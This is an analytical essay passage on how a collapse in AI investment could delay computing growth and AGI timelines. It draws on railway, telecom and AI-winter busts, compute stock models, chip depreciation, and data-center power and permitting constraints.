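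Ordinary shareholders fared worse than holders of railway bonds and preference shares. In 1850, ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83%, when investors had hoped for 10%. Bonds and preference shares, whose holders had to be paid first, paid about 5%, with almost no defaults. By 1860, investors would still lend to railways but avoided their ordinary shares. Promoters responded with complicated financing that hid how much the industry was borrowing. This financing paid for much of the 1860s boom, so investors' caution after the earlier losses made the next boom riskier but did not prevent it.

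Lenders to telecom companies fared worse, because large borrowers such as WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Caslon cites an OECD estimate that US companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004.

*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the railway mania of the 1830s as a huge, wildly speculative investment that paid off for investors. Even so, railway spending fell by 56% between 1839 and 1843. That drop would have mattered for a timeline forecast regardless of the eventual profits. An AI forecaster who is sure that today's data centers will eventually pay for themselves still can't rule out a similar drop in construction.

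### Why the technology kept improving

Ville (2004), in *Transport*, estimates that railway productivity grew 2.2% a year between 1830 and 1860, faster than for roads, canals or shipping. This average covers both the boom and the bust, so it can't show whether growth slowed after 1847. But the benefits kept growing long afterwards. *Time is Money* (2006) estimates that the time rail passengers saved in England and Wales was worth more than 10% of national income by 1912.

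Evidence on the pace of progress after 2000 is better, but mixed. The capacity of the best fiber-optic systems grew about 115% a year from 1996 to 2000, then close to 60% a year until 2004, when Doms was writing. The clock speed of Intel processors grew about 72% a year during the boom and 34% afterwards. On the logarithmic scale that timeline forecasters use, both growth rates fell by roughly 40% to 45%. Chips did better on other measures. The number of transistors per chip grew almost 60% a year from 1997 to early 2004, and manufacturers kept shrinking chip features on the faster two-year schedule they had adopted in the late 1990s.

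The bust may not have caused the slowdowns. Clock speed had grown only about 25% a year before the boom, so its growth in the late 1990s was unusually fast. Engineers were also running into heat problems. It is fairly safe to say that progress slowed from its boom-time pace in some areas but didn't stop.

One reason is that companies cut construction much more than research. The IT industry's own spending on research and development rose from $46.9 billion in 2000 to $56.5 billion in 2001, and publicly traded companies then cut theirs by perhaps 4% in 2002. Demand for the technology also held up. The FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Releases Data on High-Speed Services for Internet Access* (2002) reported a 33% rise in US high-speed connections in the second half of 2001, while telecom companies were cutting their budgets sharply.

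AI companies would find it much harder to protect research from a fall in construction. A fiber-optics company in 2001 could stop laying cable and keep its engineers in the laboratory, but an AI company's researchers run their experiments on the same kind of chips that capital spending pays for. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025.

Railways also kept improving without ever-larger budgets. Spending was flat through the 1850s, yet revenue per mile rose by about a third as traffic grew. AI progress has so far relied on spending that rises every year, so it could slow even if investors only held spending flat.

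The AI winters are the earlier busts closest in subject to today's AI investment, but their economics were different. In 1973 the British government ended support for AI research at most universities after the mathematician James Lighthill concluded in a review that the field hadn't delivered what it had promised. The US Strategic Computing Initiative spent $1 billion on hardware and AI between 1983 and 1993, or about $100 million a year. The large cloud companies now spend more than that yearly amount in an hour and a half. AI research at the time mostly required people's time, so a small group could continue with a modest grant. Researchers at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, two years into the second winter.

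AI researchers could also rely on computers getting better, because other customers were paying for the improvements. At the rate Doms reports, processor clock speeds almost quadrupled between 1987 and 1993. This progress contributed to the second AI winter. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main AI programming language, and had shipped perhaps 7,000 by 1988, but cheaper general-purpose machines took over their market. Today AI companies are leading customers for the most advanced chips, and if they stopped buying, chipmakers would lose much of the revenue that pays for the next generation.

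The busts also had different causes. Railways and fiber worked roughly as engineers had promised, but the finances failed. In the AI winters, funders left because the technology had disappointed them. Forecasters would learn little about how hard AGI is to build if investors abandoned AI because interest rates had risen. If investors left because new models had stopped improving, forecasters should expect AGI to arrive later, even before accounting for the lost compute.

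### Track, fiber and chips

Old track and fiber gained value as the technology around them improved. In 1996 a leading system could send 20 gigabits a second down a single fiber, and by 2004 it could send 1,600. An owner could therefore raise a cable's capacity many times over by replacing the equipment at its ends, without digging up the road. The underground ducts last for decades, even when the fiber inside them needs replacing.

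Only 25% of the fiber in US backbone networks was in use after the boom, according to an estimate in Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity*, partly because companies had built along the same routes between large cities. Goswami estimates that 5% to 15% was in use at the peak of the boom and says that the surplus took about a decade to absorb. Some fiber was still unused long afterwards, while companies laid new cable elsewhere, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. Odlyzko (2016) notes that the railway network was also wasteful, but suspects that a central plan drawn up in the 1840s would have been worse.

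AI chips, by contrast, lose value as newer chips improve. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, a new chip in five years will do over seven times as much work per dollar, so today's chip would be worth less than 14% of its original price even if it still worked perfectly. Princeton's Mihir Kshirsagar, whose work appears in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, argues that a glut of three-year-old chips wouldn't let newcomers challenge the technology giants the way cheap fiber did after 2000.

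The power equipment that serves AI data centers will outlast the chips, but not all of it would have other users. Harvard's Ari Peskoe told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances and that other customers could take over new power plants. He said much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary.

Shane Greenstein, also at Harvard, doubts that AI data centers could be used for much besides AI. He told Transformer that their chips are poorly suited to general computing and storage, and that many of the sites are far from users. This matters more to an investor who needs another tenant than it does for a timeline forecast, because the best use of a bankrupt company's AI chips may still be AI. Transformer suggests that after a crash, a company with enough cash and conviction could buy compute at a small fraction of its original price and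 perhaps speed up its own research.

Old chips may also last longer after a bust than they do in a boom. Doms finds circumstantial evidence that companies replaced personal computers unusually quickly in the late 1990s and kept them longer afterwards. AI companies short of money could likewise keep their chips longer. Better algorithms also let old chips do more, much as new equipment did for old fiber. At the two- to sixfold yearly gains that Bengio and colleagues report, this could outweigh several years of aging. But researchers need compute to find those algorithms, whereas owners of unused fiber could wait for others to invent better equipment.

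### Would profitable companies keep building?

The largest buyers of AI compute earn large profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. Goswami argues that these companies risk wasting their money but not going bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside funding, are more like the failed telecom companies. The large buyers' profits are probably the best reason to expect an AI bust to be milder than the telecom bust. Some managers can also ignore their shareholders for longer, most obviously at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote.

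The telecom bust only partly supports this argument. New competitors to the local phone companies, many of which had no established business, cut their spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. But all five groups in Doms's breakdown of the industry made sizable cuts, including the established phone companies. Other income lets a company keep spending but doesn't give it a reason to. The profitable railways of the 1840s weren't safe either. They had joined the expansion by building branches and buying other lines, and their profits plummeted.

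Goswami's account also describes the cloud companies as they were before 2026, with Google and Meta paying for their AI infrastructure entirely from operating cash flow. The five largest spenders' combined capex now exceeds their combined operating cash flow. They could still build a great deal without borrowing, but not at the present rate.

### How much so few cases can support

These cases can't establish how likely AI investment is to collapse. Historians study spectacular busts much more than booms that faded quietly, so a list of famous manias overstates how often manias end badly. Three of the booms discussed here are also hardly independent observations, because they took place in the same country and industry within 40 years, and the earlier ones shaped investors' expectations in the later ones.

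Each bust also had its own causes. Odlyzko traces the 1840s mania partly to good harvests that left people with money to invest. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the telecom boom and bust can be understood only alongside changes in technology and regulation, including a 1996 law that opened the industry to competition. AI has no close equivalent to those harvests or that law.

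The cases are more useful for estimating what happens once a bust has begun. In the telecom bust and the railway busts after the 1830s and 1840s booms, spending fell by more than half within three or four years. A halving of AI capex over a similar period would be an ordinary bust by historical standards. The 17% fall in total IT spending is a better guide only if AI investment is spread as widely across the economy as business IT was in 2000, but a handful of companies now do most of it.

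The technology kept improving after every bust, but so few cases are weak evidence that AI would do the same. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Counting the 1840s railways and telecom as two successes gives a 75% chance that progress would continue after the next bust, and adding both AI winters raises this to 83%. These figures assume that AI resembles the earlier cases, and its dependence on rising spending is a good reason to think it doesn't. They also cover only whether progress continues at all, and a forecast can slip by years if progress continues at half its former speed.

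Recovery times vary too widely for an average to be meaningful. Spending regained its peak after three years in business IT and six in the railways of the 1830s, but it still hadn't done so after 24 years in US telecom. A forecast that AI investment would recover within a couple of years therefore assumes a faster recovery than in any of these cases, while the assumption that it would never recover relies mostly on telecom.

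## What a fall in AI investment would do to computing power and research

A fall in AI investment would leave existing chips in place and reduce how many new ones companies add. The effect on the compute stock depends on how much companies still buy, how quickly chips improve, and how many old chips they retire:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + spending × compute per dollar

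### Two years of lower spending

Suppose the stock of compute has just tripled from 1 unit to 3, so companies bought 2 units in the past year. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, which is between the 1.3 that Epoch AI gave as the historical rate in May 2026 and the 1.49 on its dashboard in November. If companies retire no chips and the stock keeps tripling, it reaches 9 units after one year and 27 after two.

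If companies hold spending flat instead, they buy 2.8 units in the first year (2 × 1.4) and 3.9 in the second (2 × 1.4 × 1.4), and the stock reaches 9.7 units. A stock that triples every year takes about 0.9 years to grow from 9.7 to 27, so flat spending delays growth by about 0.9 years. If spending halves at once and stays there, the stock of AI compute still reaches 6.4 units, more than twice what it was when spending fell, and the delay is about 1.3 years.

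The eventual delay is longer, because spending has to grow again from a lower level. If spending is flat for two years and then grows as fast as it did before, it stays two years behind its old path. Better chips make up for about 0.6 of those years, so the stock of computing power ends up about 1.4 years late. After two years of halved spending, the stock ends up two years late. Companies could avoid this delay only by returning to the old spending path, which after two flat years would mean raising spending almost tenfold in a single year.

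If spending never recovers, the delay keeps growing. The stock takes 4.4 years instead of two to reach 27 units if spending stays flat, and about six years if spending is halved.

A stock of computing power that triples every year is also a high baseline, because it requires spending to grow 2.1-fold a year, and hyperscaler capex has been growing about 1.7-fold. With 1.7-fold growth as the baseline, two years of flat spending cause a delay of about nine months instead of eleven.

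### What chip retirements change

The table shows how many years of growth are lost after two years if companies retire a fixed share of their chips every year. In each column the stock of chips had tripled before the bust, so companies that retire more chips had been buying slightly more of them.

| Spending | No retirements | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
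| Halves | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Stops completely | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Retirements matter most when companies buy few new chips to replace old ones. The 30% retirement rate, roughly the one in GATE, is probably too high for a short bust, because two-thirds of all chips are less than a year old after a year in which the stock tripled. If every chip lasted exactly five years, companies would retire under 4% of their initial stock in the first two years of the bust.

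Companies might also retire working chips because newer ones are better. Mowshowitz's *Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (2025) argues that this makes sense only when supply exceeds demand by so much that an old chip earns less than it costs to run. There was no sign of that in October 2025, when the price of renting older chips was rising. Epoch AI reports that rental prices had risen by about another 30% by May 2026.

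A bust could create the surplus that Mowshowitz considers unlikely. But chips that owners switch off for lack of customers are still available for research, so forecasters shouldn't count them as lost. Companies short of power also have less reason to scrap old chips when fewer new ones arrive to replace them.

### From falling shares to fewer chips

This model includes only purchases. AI companies with enough money from other sources can maintain their capex when a share-price crash lowers their valuations or a credit squeeze makes loans more expensive or unavailable. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*), the same year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

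More recently, large technology companies lost market value in October 2026, as Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026) describes. Yet Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had just spent over $210 billion in a single quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined spending plans for the year barely changed. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

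In November the Nasdaq fell 10% in one week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. That same week, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). These spending and revenue figures mostly reflect decisions made before share prices fell, so they can't show that the falls had no effect.

Share prices also matter more to AI spending than they used to. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to raise $80 billion by selling shares, partly to pay for its investments. If its share price halved, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, which existing shareholders might reject. Reuters reports that Meta's plan to raise a record $97.5 billion worried its shareholders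 for this reason.

Todd has become less confident that capex would hold up in a crash. In a later exchange with readers, he writes that shares could fall without much drop in investment because the hyperscalers' other revenue is fairly stable. But he adds that this seemed more plausible in 2024, when the hyperscalers borrowed less for computing and their capex was much lower relative to revenue.

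By December, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its forecast of neocloud capital spending through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to a Yam News report on cloud spending forecasts (2026). It cut its forecast for Microsoft's data center spending by 11% and Amazon's by only 2%. The analysts blamed problems with construction and permits as well as financing, so the cuts reflect more than the credit squeeze.

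Bloomberg Intelligence now expects the combined capex of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow about 40% in 2027 and 7% to 9% in 2028. If all AI spending followed that path, the stock in the model would reach about 13 units after two years instead of 27, a loss of 0.7 years. Slower growth, without any fall in spending, could therefore cause about half the loss of an immediate halving. Other forecasts are higher. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to raise capex by 60% in 2027.

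### Orders already placed

Todd argues that past investment has already secured much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut capital spending now, that growth might not slow for a couple of years, and by then further advances in AI might have attracted new investment. One reader had argued that lower investment and weaker AI progress would reinforce each other, but became less worried after Todd raised this point.

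Suppose companies in the model have already committed to a year of purchases at the old growth rate, and spending then halves. After two years the stock is about 13 units, and the loss is 0.65 years instead of 1.3. A year later, the loss reaches the full 1.3 years. Existing orders therefore postpone the full loss by a year but don't reduce it, unless investment recovers before then. They help a great deal with a capability that is a year away, but much less with one that is five years away.

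The effect of a fall in investment also depends on how firm the orders are. A lender that has agreed to pay for chips in stages, as in Anthropic's case, may have to keep paying, but some data center customers can cancel when a project runs late.

### How much compute the leading companies could take from others

The leading AI companies could keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier, and that this was 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100 equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Their frontier AI labs probably use roughly half of that, and the rest serves cloud customers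 and products such as Instagram's recommendations.

Epoch AI concludes that these five developers probably used less than half of the total. It calls the estimates tentative, and OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their shares since then.

If spending stays flat for two years, the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.2-fold. OpenAI could still triple its compute every year if its share rose from 12% to a third. But the five developers can't all do this. If they start with nearly half of the world's compute, taking every chip that anyone else uses would little more than double their combined share. A doubling equals about 0.6 years of growth when compute triples every year, so it would offset at most two-thirds of the growth lost to flat spending.

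AI companies can rent computing power from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But long-term contracts cover much of the remaining cloud capacity, so a company that wants it may have to pay the current users to leave.

A bust might make this easier by leaving chips idle. A comment in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that Google, Microsoft and Amazon would use them for their own AI projects or offer them to partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Rents could fall a long way, because an owner who can't find a tenant at full price gains from accepting any rent above the running costs. At $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a campus that runs at 1 GW all year costs about $700 million, compared with the roughly $8 billion in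 yearly loan payments calculated earlier.

Chips would become idle only if demand for AI fell. If lenders withdrew while customers still wanted more AI than companies could supply, the chips would stay busy and expensive. A forecaster therefore can't assume both that strong revenue will protect AI companies and that they will be able to rent idle chips cheaply. If rental prices did fall, companies with long leases would keep paying the old prices, so newcomers with cash would gain the most.

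### What companies would cut

An AI company can reduce its training runs and experiments within weeks, but it may have signed data center leases for many years, and it needs to keep serving paying customers. Research is therefore easy to cut when money runs short. If a company cut research from half of its compute to a quarter, that change alone would halve its research compute, erasing 0.6 years of growth. Any loss from buying fewer chips would be additional.

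*Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to the AI 2027 scenario, argues that a bear market would lead investors to demand profits, forcing AI companies to move staff and money from research to products. These would probably be products like customer service agents, which require different skills from AI research. The essay also argues that a superhuman AI researcher would be unprofitable unless it led to AGI.

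That prediction has not held up well. Epoch AI finds that demand grew very rapidly in 2026, especially for coding and agentic work, and that Anthropic's revenue grew with it. Coding is a large part of AI research, so a company that focused on its best-selling products would still be improving an AI that helps its own researchers. It might still cut the riskier experiments, which have no customers yet.

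If demand fell, a company could also move compute from serving customers to research. For example, if it split its compute evenly between the two and its customers then used half as much, it could increase research compute by 50% without buying more chips. But its revenue would probably have fallen by about half as well.

Startups would be the most exposed. Todd expects some that earn no revenue to fail because they can't raise money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) predicts that hyperscalers will stop building data centers, especially ones they don't own, lay off workers, and pause research. Some companies that depend on hyperscaler spending, such as neoclouds and construction companies, would go out of business.

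A reply to *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that frontier research could survive inside profitable technology companies even if investors abandoned independent AI companies. Governments might also pay for it, since neither the United States nor China would want to fall behind. The surviving companies would together explore fewer approaches, although they could hire the best of the researchers who lost their jobs.

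Profits offer less protection if the whole economy is in trouble. Ramzanali distinguishes a bust within the AI industry from a wider crash in which banks lend less to everyone and consumers spend less. AI investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, so its collapse could help cause such a crash. Google and Meta would then lose advertising revenue just as they found it harder to borrow.

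### Todd and Mowshowitz against their critics

In his original essay, Todd expected a crash to cause a "modest lengthening" of AI timelines. He thought a 50% fall in AI share prices could lengthen his own timelines by perhaps a couple of years. Mowshowitz expected even less delay. He thought a 20% fall in the Nasdaq lasting six months would usually slow AI progress only slightly, and he put the chance of one within a few years at about 25%. The market as a whole had fallen that far about five times in 50 years, which implies a chance of about 27% in any three years, close to his estimate.

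One of Mowshowitz's critics asks how a fall in investment could have such a modest effect when AI companies depend on raising enormous sums for data centers and for people who produce training data. Another reader replies that the US or Chinese government could pay instead. Government money might keep a leading project going, but replacing hundreds of billions of dollars a year would take a very large program.

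Todd's critic argues more generally that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people who join the field. If the bubble burst, investment and recruitment would stop growing exponentially. The critic contrasts AI with the iPhone. In 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it, which suggests that more money would not have produced much better phones.

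The critic's argument is stronger if capex falls and stays down, and Todd agrees that this would slow AI "a lot for that time." In the stock-and-flow model, two years of halved spending eventually delay compute by two years. Todd estimated a delay of the same size, but for a fall in share prices. Mowshowitz's "slightly" seems right if share prices fall and capex doesn't, but he made that estimate in October 2025, before capex outgrew the largest companies' operating cash flow.

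A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives an optimistic projection that models by 2031 would use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when the comment was written, and says a bubble might reduce this by up to a factor of three. A threefold reduction equals one year's growth at the pace in the model, or the eventual loss from about a year and a half of flat spending. A bust as deep as the telecom or railway ones would probably cause a larger reduction.

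### After the money returns

Chip and power suppliers might not be ready when investors come back. If a chipmaker cancels a cutting-edge factory in 2027, the shortage appears only when the factory would have opened, around 2031 or 2032. By then AI companies may have the money to buy the chips it would have made. The model leaves out this delayed shortage because it assumes a dollar always buys the expected amount of compute.

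Chip prices could also fall. A 30% discount gives buyers about as much extra compute per dollar as a year of improvement in chips. Lower prices might partly offset lower spending during the bust, but they would also reduce chipmakers' profits and their ability to develop the next generation of chips.

Lenders may also stay away for years, just as railway investors avoided ordinary shares long after the 1840s. Bloomberg Intelligence expects limits on fundraising and delivery to hold back neoclouds until 2030. Nvidia now says it will be more selective about financing its customers, according to Croucher.

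### Would a crash show that AI is less capable than expected?

Investors might sell because they have learned something about AI. Todd notes that a crash, depending on its cause, could mean investors expect companies to adopt AI more slowly. He also thinks a crash could happen while AI keeps improving, for example if AI companies' revenue merely failed to double in a year.

A technical setback could also cause a fall in investment. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that an unforeseen technical obstacle could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace, though he considers this unlikely. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* treats a burst bubble as a strong sign that optimism about AI was misplaced. It cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely to lead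 to AGI. But its argument relies partly on the claim that progress from scaling is running out, and time horizons have since grown faster than before.

A share crash is weaker evidence that AI progress is about to stall when shares often crash for other reasons. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a stall, and thinks shares would crash 80% of the time if one were coming and 25% of the time if not. A crash then raises the chance of a stall to 26%. If interest rates had just jumped, a crash might be 90% likely with a stall and 60% likely without one, and it would raise the chance only to 14%.

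Many falls in share prices are false alarms. In *The Chips Are Down*, Krugman recalls Paul Samuelson's joke that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. He cites two large recent falls, after the April 2025 tariffs and during the Iran war, that did much less economic damage than investors feared. In an example from AI, Mowshowitz notes that shares fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention in early 2025, though he thinks the news should have raised them if anything.

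The November 2026 fall is weak evidence about AI's capabilities. Croucher describes high interest rates, Anthropic's stock market debut and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, none of which made AI models worse. In the same week, METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who can measure the models directly learns little about them from share prices, though prices may still help predict future revenue.

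Investors may not have been betting on AGI. *Finance and AI Timelines* notes that OpenAI was worth about four times as much as Anthropic in 2025, even though Anthropic seemed to lead in AI coding, and concludes that investors were paying for OpenAI's popularity with consumers. If so, a fall in OpenAI's value would mostly have meant that investors expected less revenue from subscriptions and advertising.

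## Construction times, grid connections and permits

A company that has raised the money for a data center still needs a site, permission to use it, and power. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program had 0.3 GW running at Abilene, Texas, in April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 GW by 2029, a thirtyfold increase, with six more US sites under construction. Meeting that schedule depends partly on county boards and utilities, which investors do not control.

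### From a funded plan to a running site

Developers usually secure land first, then ask a city or county to approve its use for a data center. Local officials can refuse, and have done so more often in 2026.

Federal environmental review applies mainly to projects that need federal land, money or permits. These reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI expect them to be less of an obstacle in the current political climate. Most private sites need only state and local permits, including air pollution permits. A site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter federal requirements. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within a few hours, so companies keep diesel for emergencies and burn natural gas for regular power.

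Grid interconnection often takes longest. *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes the process, which is roughly the same on every major US grid. The grid operator simulates the hours of highest demand to find which lines and transformers the new site would overload, then estimates the cost of upgrades. If the customer wants to proceed, the operator designs the physical connection and gives a second quote. Once the customer and the operator have signed an agreement, the utility starts building the upgrades.

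Each project's study assumes that earlier applicants will pay for certain upgrades, so when one of them withdraws, the operator may have to redo the later studies. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests they submitted since 2000, partly because some apply in several places for one project or before they have any customers. In October 2025, data centers seeking a connection to the main Texas grid would together have drawn 143.5 GW, more than the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW.

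Developers in some regions wait up to seven years to bring a data center online, according to *Large Load Reform*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. More complete figures exist for power plants, which join a separate but similar queue. Their median wait rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) finds that waits shortened in the first half of 2026, though proposed plants totaling 1,919 GW were still in the queue at the end of June.

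Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Data centers are quicker, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. However, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 US projects, finds that build times have fallen by five months.

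That improvement applies only to projects that break ground. Epoch AI also counts from the start of land clearing or construction, so its durations exclude any earlier years spent on zoning or in a grid queue.

Many steps can overlap. A developer can apply for permits before the money arrives, order chips during construction, and open the first buildings while crews work on the rest. If zoning takes nine months, construction 18 months and the grid connection four years, doing them one after another takes more than six years, but a developer who applies for the connection at the start can open after four. If on-site generators are ready within two years, the site can open after two years and three months, as soon as construction ends.

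### Edelman and Ho's lead times

Edelman and Ho estimate how the lead time grows with the amount one AI company invests in compute.

| Investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
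| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

A straight line through these estimates rises by about one year for every tenfold increase in investment, the rate Edelman and Ho use. Without the last row, the new chip factory, it rises by only about nine months per tenfold increase.

Edelman and Ho expect OpenAI's compute to be worth $1 trillion around 2035 instead of 2030, but adding a year per tenfold step doesn't by itself explain that five-year delay. Growing from about $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, and takes 5.3 years at the 2.2-fold annual growth they assume. One extra year per step adds only 1.8 years. They write that the delays "accumulate" but give no formula.

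The delay does come to about five years if each expansion has to wait for the one before it. At first, a 2.2-fold expansion takes one year. By the time compute is worth $1 trillion, the lead time is 1.8 years longer, so the same expansion takes 2.8 years. The extra wait averages 0.9 years over the whole period, which adds 4.9 years across 5.3 expansions. A company that orders each expansion before finishing the last one is delayed by the extra 1.8 years only once.

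This assumption fits Edelman and Ho's argument that investors prefer to pay for compute in stages and check the returns before continuing. The table shows the delay to the trillion-dollar mark under both assumptions. It includes smaller increases in lead time because they mention eight months per tenfold step elsewhere in the article and consider four months plausible.

| Extra lead time per tenfold step | Expansions overlap | Each expansion waits for the last |
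|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

AI companies currently start new expansions before earlier ones have shown results. Anthropic's lenders committed much of their money before its revenue surged, and its suppliers are already planning equipment for 2028. The shorter delays therefore seem more realistic for now, but the longer ones would become more realistic if lenders insisted on seeing results first.

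Lead times also seem to have lengthened less than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. But the fastest builders set the records, so typical projects may be slower. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was normal for a project of that size. Edelman and Ho put the lead time for Meta's much larger Hyperion at four to five years, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives January 2028 as the opening date for Hyperion's first phase.

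### Does power limit the build-out?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have made similar statements, though they would benefit from policies that gave them power sooner. Grid operators have less reason to exaggerate. According to Works in Progress, the main Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in summer 2028. In 2025, PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand.

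National totals look more manageable. Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of the country's power generation. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the United States is technically capable of producing the extra gas and building the pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. These obstacles still matter, because a missing permit can keep a data center from operating just as a missing turbine can.

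On-site gas is the quickest way around the grid queue. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have started using turbines before it had permits for them, in which case it saved some time by not waiting for permits. Stargate's Abilene site also started with on-site gas, and 62% of data centers are considering some kind of off-grid power. But gas turbines are in short supply and utilities want them too, so on-site gas may not work for all projects at once, even though it worked for a few early ones.

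Flexible demand could free up power that the grid already has. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and in 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time. A data center that agrees to cut its consumption sharply for 1% to 5% of the year can sometimes get power that would otherwise be unavailable. Even if it shut down for 5% of the year, it would lose only 5% of its annual computing, about the percentage by which the world's stock of computing grows in two weeks. It would lose far more by waiting years for a new transmission line. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, which makes an investor's case for flexible demand, argues that it now matters far more to get AI data centers running quickly than to keep them running all the time.

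AI companies can also afford to pay high prices for electricity. Each year, a 1 GW campus spends less than a tenth as much on electricity as on loan payments, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 8%. By contrast, if the owner had already bought about $27 billion of chips and had to leave them idle for a year, they would lose about $9 billion in value as better chips arrived.

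Data center developers can't get a transmission line built faster by bidding more for power, and their bids can raise prices for everyone else. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion for future generating capacity in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress attributes much of the cost to PJM's slow interconnection queue. Households eventually pay these costs through their bills, which gives them a reason to oppose new data centers.

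Through 2027, power will probably affect where and when individual sites open more than it affects total compute. Memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in chip output in 2025, and companies that can't get power at one site can still look for another. The years after that are much less certain. Works in Progress cites a projection, partly by Epoch AI, that AI will use 100 GW worldwide in 2030 if it keeps growing at its 2025 rate. The AI Futures Project's estimate for the same year is more than four times as high, and power would almost certainly limit growth well before the industry reached that level.

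### Federal rules for large electricity users

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to speed up connections for users that need more than 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules for large users or propose better ones. It asked them to address how to speed up studies, share transmission costs fairly, handle data centers that have their own generators, and serve users that can reduce demand. It also asked for a way to study new power plants together with the nearby data centers they would serve.

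*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted. *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, points out that the orders themselves didn't change any grid operator's terms. They also don't cover the main Texas grid.

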